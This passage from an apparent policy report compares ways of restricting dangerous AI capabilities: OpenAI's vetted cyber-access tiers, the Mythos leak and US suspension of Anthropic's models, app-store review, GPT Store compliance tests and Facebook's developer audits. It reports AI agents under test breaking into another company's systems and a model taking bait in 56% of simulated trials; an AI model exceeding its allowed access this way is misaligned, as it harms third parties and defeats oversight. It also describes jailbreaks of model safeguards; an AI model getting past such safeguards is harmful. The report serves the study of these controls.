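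Checking a customer's passport does not show whether they are honest, but it gives investigators someone to look for. OpenAI expected many companies to soon offer models with similar capabilities, including open-weight models, so it said it aimed to get its best tools to defenders first.

In April, OpenAI announced that it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, trained to refuse less often. The model could also search software for flaws without seeing the source code. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the first users would be vetted security companies, organisations and researchers. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers whose work it could not see, such as those who reached its models through another company's platform.

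Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who uses them. OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" and did not think it appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. But it still decides who gets access, and among the factors it now weighs is an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which is much less objective than an identity check.

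By May there were three levels, and OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrated them with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

- **Ordinary GPT-5.5** refused to write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. It offered to help check whether a website was affected.
- **GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access** wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but would not run it against a live target.
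- **GPT-5.5-Cyber** carried out the live test. OpenAI offered this model in a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure.

At the middle level, OpenAI continued to block password theft, malware deployment and attacks on other people's systems. The top level was meant for authorised work such as *penetration testing*, in which a company pays experts to break into its own network. In OpenAI's example, the target was a test service, but the request did not show who owned it, so the answer was safe only if OpenAI had approved the right customer.

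OpenAI also tightened account security, because a criminal who cannot get approval may try to steal an approved account. From 1 June, individuals who used the most permissive models had to turn on a setting that replaces passwords with phishing-resistant sign-in methods. Organisations could instead attest that their own sign-in systems met this standard. OpenAI later required individuals to use a physical security key, and those without one would return to ordinary access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The deadline for this change moved from 1 September to 1 October.

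### What an approved customer gets now

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By late November, the terms on OpenAI's help page were as follows:

| Access | Who can get it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Any customer | Nothing: the usual safeguards apply, including on GPT-6 Astra |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved organisations, and adults who pass an identity check and use a security key | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, such as GPT-6 Sol, but not on Astra |
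| Daybreak Red | Organisations with a separate approval | Fewer refusals on Astra, and use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations with a further approval for this model | Use of the newest specialised model |

OpenAI's two Daybreak tiers differ greatly in what they allow. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a test of how often models complete advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits together or getting past a login. Ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them. With Daybreak Blue it completed 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Daybreak Red, completed 95.0%. Blue is for more routine work, so its low figure is expected. But for the riskiest requests, the lower tiers prevent misuse mainly through the model's refusals, while the top tier relies almost entirely on vetting and monitoring.

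Vetting became more important with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the level it calls Critical. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it to the public two days later but limited its use for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The public version would review code and repair flaws but refused to write even a demonstration exploit, according to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

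OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Daybreak Blue customers would get the advanced functions after the testers. Nearly three months later, those customers still had only the standard version, and OpenAI said on its help page that it was working on it. The same limit applied to the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

An attacker whom OpenAI would not approve for the permissive version can still buy the public one and try to get round its safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, known as *jailbreaks*, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for help with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters and account checks should catch some of the remaining 8.5%. But vetting customers protects people only to the extent that the public version's safeguards hold.

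The Daybreak terms also bar approved customers from extending their access to unverified users. Customers may use it for internal security work, but may not resell it, pass it on or build it into a product. A company that already serves the public through OpenAI's API has to keep its Daybreak work in a separate project.

OpenAI makes an exception for selected partners. In June, it began letting approved security vendors use its models in products for their own customers, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported. By September, there were more than 35 such products and services. Working through vendors is probably the easiest way to help a small hospital that has no security researchers, but OpenAI has to trust each vendor to know who is using its products.

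### The outsiders who used Mythos Preview

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and withheld it from the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and then to about 40 more organisations. By June, Glasswing had grown to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

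Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of members of a private online forum had gained access to the model on the day Anthropic announced the plan, and had used it regularly since. The report relied on an unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documents Bloomberg had seen. One member of the group was a contractor to Anthropic or worked for one. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment.

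Bloomberg reported that the group had not used the model for cyberattacks, as summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). That is reassuring about these users but is little evidence of how the next ones would behave, because criminals with the same access would have had no reason to tell a journalist.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak was "bound to happen". He thought thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. With that many people, a leak can be likely even if each person poses little risk. Suppose 2,000 people can use a model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of letting in an outsider, through carelessness or on purpose. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak in a year is 86%.

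Lindner went further and said that if a random forum had obtained the model, China already had it. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites no evidence for this guess. Still, a company that plans for 150 partners should assume that someone will gain unauthorized access and focus on detecting it quickly. The forum's members reportedly still had access when Bloomberg published its story. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests but doesn't prove that it learned about them from someone outside the company.

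Anthropic could at least switch off the copy the forum's members were using. Security keys would help against a stolen password but not much against a contractor who already has valid access. To guard against misuse by contractors, a provider needs to limit what each partner's staff can reach and check traffic for unfamiliar users, including in its vendors' systems.

### When the government chose the customers

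On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either.

The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and took effect immediately. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes it as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. A provider that collects little information about its customers cannot carry out a narrow restriction.

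The order came after the government learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government's letter did not specify its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

The worry behind the order was serious because Fable and Mythos were the same underlying model. A reliable way around Fable's safeguards would have given the public what Anthropic had reserved for its partners. David Sacks, who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". It's not very surprising that officials wanted a say in who could use a model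 its maker had reportedly described that way.

Anthropic replied that this particular bypass was trivial. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that all eight produced the same demonstration. If that is right, taking Fable away only denied attackers what they could easily get elsewhere.

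This conclusion served Anthropic's interests, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and said that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the action. The government did not publish a technical case that outsiders could weigh against these views.

The government relaxed its restrictions in stages:

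- **26 June:** It allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure.
- **30 June:** It lifted the export controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported.
- **1 July:** Anthropic made Fable 5 available again worldwide, 19 days after shutting it off.

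For a few days, selected organisations could use the more dangerous version while nobody could use the safer one. This makes some sense if the government trusted a short list of known defenders more than it trusted Fable's safeguards, but less if the danger was that the public could use Fable to do things GPT-5.5 could already do.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to future models, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

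OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers, whom it did not name, because the administration had asked it to start small. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reported that customers needed the administration's approval. On 9 July the administration approved a broad release and OpenAI opened the model to the public, according to Quartz (2026).

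OpenAI complied but said such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model.

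Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that political appointees were deciding "company by company" who got the newest model. An executive order earlier in June had created a framework for the government to examine advanced models for up to 30 days before release. But the order described participation as voluntary, and the government had not finished the framework when it began limiting access.

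Officials may sometimes have to act on secret evidence before the rules are ready, but here they could still have set an expiry date for the restriction, said what the company had to fix, and explained how an excluded customer could apply. A hospital that needed Sol in late June had no published criteria to meet, whereas OpenAI's own programme at least has an application form.

### Is there less misuse?

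Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a figure that would show whether reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted customers works better. OpenAI could report how many applicants it turned away, how many approved customers it later removed, and how often investigators traced an attack to an approved account. OpenAI's application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, says the company's checks are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" but reduce the risk when combined with other safeguards.

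Reserving dangerous capabilities for vetted customers seems likely to work better. An anonymous criminal now has to obtain an identity that passes inspection, get approval for a believable purpose, and then misuse the model while OpenAI is watching. Daybreak Red also requires an approved organisation, and a project that uses GPT-6 Cyber accepts requests only from internet addresses on an approved list. Many criminals would surely look for an easier tool, but figures are missing on how many of them find one and how much damage they do with it.

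Vetting customers also cannot stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In the Hugging Face incident in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into another company's systems, with no malicious customer involved. OpenAI later simulated the test with bait in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went for the bait in 56% of the trials, while Astra never did. For this kind of harm, better training probably matters more than stricter vetting.

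### Are defenders fixing flaws faster?

There is more evidence here, some of it impressive. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said in April that it had used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 that Mozilla rated high severity, and that Mozilla had begun releasing fixes soon after receiving the reports. Attackers can no longer use the repaired flaws against people who install the updates.

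GPT-6 Cyber wrote working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same tools. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) points out that all these figures come from OpenAI's own tests. The Linux result shows how capable the model is, which is as much a reason to restrict it as a sign that it helps defenders.

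Only part of this came from vetted customers. OpenAI's own staff used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs code from websites, and Google fixed a serious vulnerability as a result. OpenAI could have done that without giving any customer the model. SpecterOps, a security company, is a better example of a customer benefiting from access. Its technology chief said the model had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not solved after weeks of occasional attempts. OpenAI chose that customer and quoted the technology chief in its launch announcement, so the example is not a random sample.

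Finding flaws also helps only if someone fixes them. In August, OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had found more than 400 vulnerabilities in the core of one popular operating system, and that the company was still working with others to disclose and fix them. Until the fixes reach users, such a list is useful to both defenders and attackers.

Restricting access to vetted customers is harder to compare with releasing the full model to everyone on the same day. More defenders would then be looking for flaws, but so would more attackers, and an attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw. This favours giving defenders a head start, provided that they use it, as Mozilla clearly did.

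OpenAI has a good opportunity to measure the benefit. In September it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for defenders with few resources, such as water utilities and community banks. If more utilities apply than it can help at once, it could choose at random which start first. After three months, it could compare how many serious flaws remained at those utilities and at the ones still waiting. This would show whether access to the models makes these organisations safer or only identifies more problems for their staff, though it would not measure misuse.

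### Defenders who did not qualify

OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reports that about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had Daybreak access by September. Many other defenders were still using the ordinary models, and Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading companies' models.

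Vetting most clearly disadvantages independent researchers. An individual with a paid subscription, a government ID and a security key can apply for Daybreak Blue, but individuals cannot apply for Red. Someone who looks for flaws in open-source software at weekends therefore can't get the same tools as a large consultancy, however good their record. OpenAI has reason to favour organisations, which are easier to investigate and have more to lose. But the Mythos leak suggests that organisations bring their own risks, because each has many employees and contractors.

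Approved users can lose access too. On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI apologises for an error that made some users verify themselves again. They had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of getting their access back. Losing access could be quite damaging for a researcher in the middle of investigating an attack.

Defenders outside the United States have often had to wait longer. The government first allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 only for US organisations, and at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners. OpenAI's $1 billion commitment also starts in the United States, with partner countries to follow. But a hospital in Kenya may run the same software as one in Ohio, and once a fix for that software is public, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was. The Kenyan hospital then needs to install the update quickly,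 even if no one there has used the model that found the flaw.

Reserving capabilities for vetted customers also inconveniences ordinary customers. Wybitul expected identity checks to leave people who ignored them no worse off, but that holds only if the ordinary safeguards stay the same. Anthropic deliberately set Fable's filters to block more harmless requests than in any earlier release, and OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to security. Most customers would probably still prefer a strong model that is sometimes overcautious to having no access to it, as happened with Fable 5 between 12 June and 1 July.

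## How does app-store review compare?

Apple opened the App Store in 2008 and reviews every app in it. Google runs a similar review for Google Play, the main store on Android phones. App-store reviewers can install and use the finished product, while OpenAI relied on a form and a short video to review GPT-3 apps. Apple and Google also publish yearly figures on their reviews, which OpenAI never did.

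### How an app gets into a store, and out again

A developer first needs an account, which the store can refuse. Google verifies developers so that every app has someone accountable for it and banned developers can't easily return under another name. For banking, healthcare and some other sensitive fields, Apple accepts apps only from the legal entity that provides the service, according to Apple's *App Review*.

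The developer then submits the app with a description, screenshots, answers to age-rating questions and a working login. Under Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, the developer must keep the app's servers running during the review and describe every new feature. If the app needs particular hardware, such as a talking toy, Apple may ask for the hardware or a video of it.

Automated checks narrow down what people need to look at. Google runs more than 10,000 checks on each app. Apple's systems look for copies of other apps and flag suspicious changes in updates. Apple completes 90% of its reviews in under 24 hours.

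If Apple rejects an app, it tells the developer which rule the app broke. The developer can fix the app, argue with the reviewers, or appeal to Apple's App Review Board. Over 40% of unresolved issues are mundane problems with incomplete apps, such as crashes or leftover placeholder text.

Google's *Enforcement Process* describes a series of penalties. If Google rejects an update, the previous version stays in the store. If it removes an app, the developer can submit a corrected version. A suspension also counts as a strike against the developer, and Google can terminate the account after several strikes. Termination removes all the developer's apps and closes related accounts, along with any new account the developer tries to open. Google says developers get one appeal per penalty.

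### Two million rejections

According to its *2025 App Store Transparency Report*, Apple reviewed 9.1 million submissions that year, about 25,000 a day, and rejected 2.09 million (23%). It also removed 166,899 apps and terminated 193,035 developer accounts, nearly all of them for fraud. Google blocked 1.75 million apps in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts.

Few of Apple's decisions concerned the kinds of harm a talking toy bear might cause. Apple cited its safety rules in about 7% of rejections. It made 98% of its removals because of fraud or because the apps were outdated, and it removed only 360 apps for sexual content.

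Many apps also changed after Apple approved them. Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) reports that the company removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as, for example, puzzles or calculators before their developers altered them to commit fraud. A more careful first review might still have missed them, because the fraudulent part may not have existed yet.

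Like counts of banned accounts, these totals don't measure harm prevented. Neither company reports how many harmful apps it let in, how long they stayed, or how many people they hurt. An app that fails review four times adds four rejections to Apple's total.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Google blocked 26% fewer apps in 2025 than in 2024 and says its defences deterred people from submitting bad ones, according to Engadget's *Google Play used AI to help block 1.75 million bad apps*. Deterrence could explain the fall, but so could worse detection. Apple's removals roughly doubled from 82,509 in 2024, a figure given in heise's *Apple's App Store transparency report*. This could reflect more fraud, better detection or a bigger clear-out of old apps.

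An outsider can learn more by choosing one kind of forbidden app and looking for it.

### Searching the stores for "nudify" apps

The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, did this in January 2026 with apps that use AI to undress people in photographs. Both stores prohibit these apps, and Google's rules specifically mention apps that claim to undress people, even as a prank.

Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reports 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could undress a woman in a picture or put her face on a naked body. Of these, 38 were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The group searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress", and tested dozens of the top results along with apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC. It tested them with AI-generated pictures of clothed women who don't exist.

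The apps had about 705 million downloads between them. Many were general photo and video editors, so this figure doesn't measure how many people tried to undress someone, let alone how many were victims. The group also counted apps that put women in bikinis, and included some apps based on their advertised templates because testing them would have cost money. But many of the violations were clear. One app, Bodiva, completely undressed the test figure after a tap on a template called "Show Off Body".

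Apple said it removed 28 of the apps and warned other developers to fix theirs. Google removed 31. Apple's removals from this one outside list nearly equaled the average of 30 apps a month it had removed for sexual content in 2025.

The Tech Transparency Project repeated the exercise for a second report, published in April. This time it tested the top ten results, including advertisements, for each of seven search terms. The group's *Dangerous by Design* reports that 18 of the 46 apps found in Apple's store could digitally undress women, as could 20 of the 49 in Google's. The searches were chosen to find such apps, so the share of about 40% in each store doesn't apply to all apps there.

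The stores also helped people find nudify apps. Apple showed ads for them at the top of three of the searches, and when the group typed "AI NS", Apple suggested "image to video ai nsfw". According to the report, the stores listed 31 nudify apps as suitable for minors. After receiving the findings, Apple removed 15 apps and Google removed seven.

The Tech Transparency Project suggests that Apple and Google may have been less vigilant because they earned money from the apps. The January apps had earned $117 million over their lifetimes, and the stores take up to 30%, so the two companies together would have received at most about $35 million, plus any advertising revenue. That is very little for companies of their size, so poor enforcement seems a more likely explanation than greed.

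Some developers improved their apps. The maker of AI Dress Up, which had more than 10 million downloads, released a stricter Android version after the group contacted it. Three apps that had produced nudity in January no longer did in later tests, though they still put women in bikinis. Publicity, the stores' warnings and the developers' embarrassment could all have contributed.

The store itself may matter. WonderSnap's Google Play version undressed the test figure, while its iPhone version refused the same request with a warning about sensitive content. The developer may have been more worried about Apple's review, although one app is weak evidence.

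In May, a coalition of 55 civil society groups asked US state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google over these apps, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026).

### The calls to remove X and Grok

The January search followed a bigger scandal, in which users of the social network X had been asking Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women to show them in bikinis or underwear. Some of the pictures showed minors. Three Democratic senators and a coalition of women's and advocacy groups called on Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps.

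The X and Grok apps both stayed in the app stores. Apple threatened to remove Grok but did not, according to Apple World Today's *Apple and Google’s app stores continue to host dozens of ‘nudify’ apps* (2026). X first limited image generation to paying subscribers, then said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. When the Tech Transparency Project tested the Grok app for its April report, the app blocked requests to undress women.

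Apple's threat may have helped, but other pressures may have too. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations, and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

One advantage of app stores is that they can act against a company that runs its own models. No outside model provider could have cut off xAI's Grok, but Apple and Google could have removed its app. The episode also suggests that a store finds it much easier to remove 28 obscure photo editors than one of the world's largest social networks.

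### OpenAI's own stores

*LLM Platform Security* (2023) examined one of the stores OpenAI has run, which offered plugins that connected ChatGPT to other companies' services. It found a plugin that asked users for money and others that sent instructions to ChatGPT in their replies, although OpenAI's rules prohibited both.

The GPT Store followed in 2024. It offers *custom GPTs*, versions of ChatGPT that people set up with written instructions, files and links to other services. OpenAI banned GPTs "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship", but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" returned several of them.

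OpenAI runs the GPT Store and also provides the models its GPTs use. It can read a custom GPT's instructions, test the finished product, monitor its conversations, and remove it without giving the developer a chance to switch models. If combining a store's controls with a model provider's were enough to enforce the rules, the GPT Store should have been very well policed.

In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) used software to test whether GPTs in the store followed OpenAI's rules. The software searched the store with keywords for romance, cybersecurity and academic cheating, three areas the rules cover. It found 821 GPTs and could test 782 of them. For each one, GPT-4o wrote five direct requests to break the relevant rule, based on the GPT's description, and then judged the answers. A GPT failed if it gave even one forbidden answer.

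Overall, 58.7% failed. The rate was 98.0% for the romantic GPTs, about two thirds for the academic ones and 7.4% for the cybersecurity ones.

But most of the failures came from the underlying model, not the developers' instructions. The researchers gave 688 of the sets of requests to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4. Of the 382 sets that had made a custom GPT fail, 348 (91%) also made ordinary ChatGPT fail. One popular GPT meant to summarise documents wrote a whole university essay on request. ChatGPT would have done the same, so removing that GPT from the store would have done very little to stop a student who wanted to cheat.

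The romantic GPTs are harder to assess. OpenAI's rule concerned what a GPT was *dedicated* to, but the test measured whether it would go along with a romantic request. The keywords included "relationship", so some of the GPTs that failed may have been advice tools that agreed to an odd request. But the purpose of a GPT called "girlfriend" is clear from its name, without the five test questions.

The 58.7% figure calls for caution for other reasons too. The researchers chose their sample using keywords meant to find likely offenders, and they had to turn OpenAI's short rules into detailed criteria. They checked the automated judge against a person's decisions on only 40 answers, though the two agreed on nearly all of them. The test could also miss problems that emerge only in longer conversations, as they did with the Kumma bear.

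When the researchers emailed OpenAI their evidence, the company asked them to report each GPT separately through a public form. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. The evaluation had cost $10.06, about 1.3 cents per GPT, so OpenAI could easily have afforded to run a similar one.

ChatGPT now also has a directory of apps that connect to other companies' services. Under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), OpenAI may review or test an app at any time but has no obligation to monitor it. OpenAI can refuse or remove an app for any reason, and developers can appeal. These apps are harder to check than custom GPTs because part of each one runs on the developer's servers, where the developer can change it after review.

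### What the reviewer sees, and what removal does

An app-store reviewer sees what users will see, such as the app's name, screenshots, age rating and buttons, while a model provider sees the requests the app sends, so each can miss what is obvious to the other. A reviewer can tell what an app is for from a template labelled "AI remove clothes", but the model provider might receive only a photograph and an innocuous-looking instruction. The provider can, however, see what a chatbot tells a lonely teenager after the app is released, which a reviewer who tests it for a few minutes won't see.

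The model provider is also better placed than Apple to notice when an app changes. Apple forbids apps from downloading code that changes their features after review, but much of an AI app's behaviour depends on a system prompt and a model that the developer controls from a server and can replace without submitting an update. Apple would learn of the change only if it tested the app again or somebody complained. The provider receives the new system prompt with the next request, or notices that the requests have stopped.

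Removing an app from a store stops new downloads there, but people who already have the app can generally keep using it. Revoking a developer's model access affects those existing users too, because every copy of the app loses the model at once, until the developer connects another.

A hypothetical app that has one million users, gains 100,000 a month, and is never deleted would be used for 19.2 million user-months over the next year. Removing it from every store would prevent 7.2 million of them, or about 38%, by blocking new downloads. Revoking its model access would prevent only about 3% if the developer found a substitute in two weeks. Revocation would prevent more use than removal only if the developer went without a model for more than five and a half months.

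App-store removal is therefore usually the stronger penalty for a phone app that could run on many models, which is also why developers and competition authorities have fought Apple over how it uses this power. But developers can still reach users in other ways. Android owners can install apps from outside Google Play, and iPhone owners in the EU and Japan can use other marketplaces. Apple still checks the iPhone apps in those marketplaces, but against fewer rules, which don't include its ban on pornographic material. Elsewhere, a developer whom Apple rejects can build a website, and Apple recommends this in its guidelines.

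Many products never pass through an app store, including websites, customer-service chatbots inside a bank's own systems, and software sold directly to other businesses. A model provider can see the requests from any of these that use its API.

### The same bear and the same nudify app

If the bear needs a phone app, the app has to pass Apple's review. The reviewer would probably check that the app connects to the bear, has a privacy policy and doesn't crash. Kumma took about ten minutes of conversation to reach sexual topics, and Apple handles 25,000 submissions a day, so a reviewer is unlikely to chat with the bear for long enough. Even if Apple later removed the app, bears that parents had already set up might well keep talking.

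OpenAI could immediately stop those bears from talking, at least until the toy maker switched models. The closest equivalent to app-store removal for a toy is a shop refusing to sell it, as Amazon did with several brands of AI toys.

App-store review and developer gating can both fail on the same product. The Tech Transparency Project found an iPhone app called Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat by searching the App Store for "undress". When the group uploaded a picture of a clothed woman, the app warned that its service provider, xAI, might process the image. The group then asked to see the woman topless, and the app generated the image.

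Apple had approved the app for users aged 16 and over, despite its name. xAI had supplied the model that generated the image, although the group found that xAI's own Grok app refused such requests. Either company could have found the problem by testing the app with one photograph and a one-sentence prompt.

The developer, Masaki Matsushita, said he hadn't known Grok could produce such extreme images. He tightened the moderation settings, renamed the app and raised its age rating to 18. The app still uses Grok. If he was telling the truth, he was careless, and a warning was enough. Banning him from Grok would have affected one app, while a stricter default in xAI's API could have protected people from every app that used the API.

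Bodiva is a better candidate for removal from the store because undressing people was one of its advertised features. The group didn't identify the model behind it. If the model was open-weight, no provider could have revoked access, but Apple could still remove the app.

### Could stores and providers share what they know?

The warning about xAI in Matsushita's app suggests a useful link between the two controls. iDrop News' *Apple’s New App Store Rules Aim to Stamp Out Copycat Apps* reports that Apple requires apps to disclose when they share personal data with another company's AI and to ask the user's permission first. Apple can therefore often find out which provider an app uses, but the provider may not know that the app is in a store or what age rating it has.

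A provider could close that gap by asking developers for a link to their store listing when they sign up. If an app listed as suitable for nine-year-olds started sending sexual requests, the provider would have good reason to investigate. The provider could also tell the store when it bans a developer for serious abuse, so that the store can retest the app, including whatever model the developer has switched to. In return, a store that removes a nudify app could alert the company whose model the app used.

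The store should run its own test before acting on such a report. Otherwise, if a provider bans an honest developer by mistake, the developer would lose both the model and their customers on the same day.

Sharing information this way would help most with phone apps that use a well-known provider's model. It would do nothing about a nudify website running on an open-weight model, because neither an app store nor a model provider can shut the site down.

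## What do other platforms and customer-screening schemes show?

Facebook let outside developers build on its service years before OpenAI did. Like OpenAI, it could set rules, monitor the requests that developers' software sent, and cut developers off. Microsoft later went further by requiring customers to get approval to use one of its AI products. Banks and makers of synthetic DNA also routinely check who their customers are.

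### The quiz that copied 30 million profiles

In April 2010, Facebook launched an API that let apps collect information about its users. Anyone who installed a game or quiz also gave its developer their friends' birthdays, photos, home towns and work histories, unless those friends had found and changed the right setting. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) alleges that Facebook generally did not vet developers before giving them access, but had them tick a box to accept its rules. An automated tool checked that each app linked to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not check the policy's contents.

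In a September 2013 audit, Facebook found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data in 30 days, about 33 times its number of monthly users. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop giving developers access to friends' data, but gave existing apps another year. According to the complaint, it then privately let more than two dozen developers keep that access, a few of them until June 2018.

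One of the existing apps was a personality survey by an academic researcher in Britain. According to the US securities regulator's *Complaint* (SEC, 2019), his company had about 270,000 people paid to install it in 2014, with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica covering the cost. He also obtained data on their friends, which brought the total to tens of millions of people. He gave Cambridge Analytica names, birthdays, page likes and personality scores for about 30 million Americans, over 100 for each person who took the survey.

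Facebook's rules prohibited this transfer, but the company learned of it from a British newspaper in December 2015, much as OpenAI learned about Kumma from PIRG. Facebook told both parties to delete the data, and Cambridge Analytica said it had. Six months later, the researcher admitted that he had handed over the underlying profile data as well as the scores, contrary to what both had told Facebook in December. Facebook did not disclose the breach publicly until March 2018.

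Revoking access could not have helped those 30 million people, because the researcher had finished the transfer by the end of May 2015. In the *c × d × p × t* estimate, *t* was close to zero. Facebook could ask for the data back, but it had no way to check who had kept a copy.

### What 69,000 suspensions achieved

Facebook began a large audit of its developers in March 2018. Archibong (2019), in *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation*, reported that the audit had covered millions of apps and that the company had suspended tens of thousands. But the suspended apps came from only about 400 developers, and many of the apps were tests that had never gone live.

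Facebook suspended 69,000 apps, or roughly 170 per developer, according to court documents in Massachusetts. In the vast majority of cases, the developers had failed to answer Facebook's emails, according to Global News' *Facebook suspends ‘tens of thousands’ of apps after Cambridge Analytica investigation*. Suspending a dormant app is sensible, since somebody might misuse it later, but it doesn't show that anyone was in danger.

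More worryingly, the same documents show that Facebook had identified about 10,000 apps that might also have misused personal data, as Anchorage Daily News' *Facebook suspends tens of thousands of apps following data investigation* (2019) reports. The Department of Justice says Facebook could not work out where most of the data had gone, partly because it had kept no organised record of what it released. An audit that starts years later can do little to make up for such poor records.

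Massachusetts had to go to court over the audit's findings. According to Justia's summary of *Attorney General v. Facebook, Inc*, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover most of what the state had demanded, but that a separate protection for material prepared for litigation applied to the documents.

### Can a provider take back what a model has written?

A language model's provider has the same problem with products that keep working after it cuts off access. A talking bear stops talking when that happens, but a finished piece of malware still runs. MiniMax can keep training models on the answers it collected from Claude even after losing every account.

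Revoking access is therefore most useful against products that need a steady supply of answers. If one answer is enough to cause harm, the provider has to deny the customer access beforehand or rely on the model to refuse.

Revoking access also leaves the developer with whatever it has collected from its own users. If OpenAI cuts off a toy maker that has been recording children, the recordings stay on the toy maker's servers. OpenAI could require the company to delete them, but it would be relying on a signed promise, as Facebook did.

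The provider can see part of how a developer uses its model, whereas Facebook could not see what developers did with profile data once it had left its servers.

### What regulators required of Facebook

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion in July 2019. The FTC's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* describes the order that followed, which requires developers to certify every year that they comply with Facebook's terms and to state why they need each type of data. Facebook must cut off any developer that doesn't certify, unless the developer fixes the problem within 30 days. Facebook must also monitor developers through manual reviews and automated scans, and test their compliance at least once a year.

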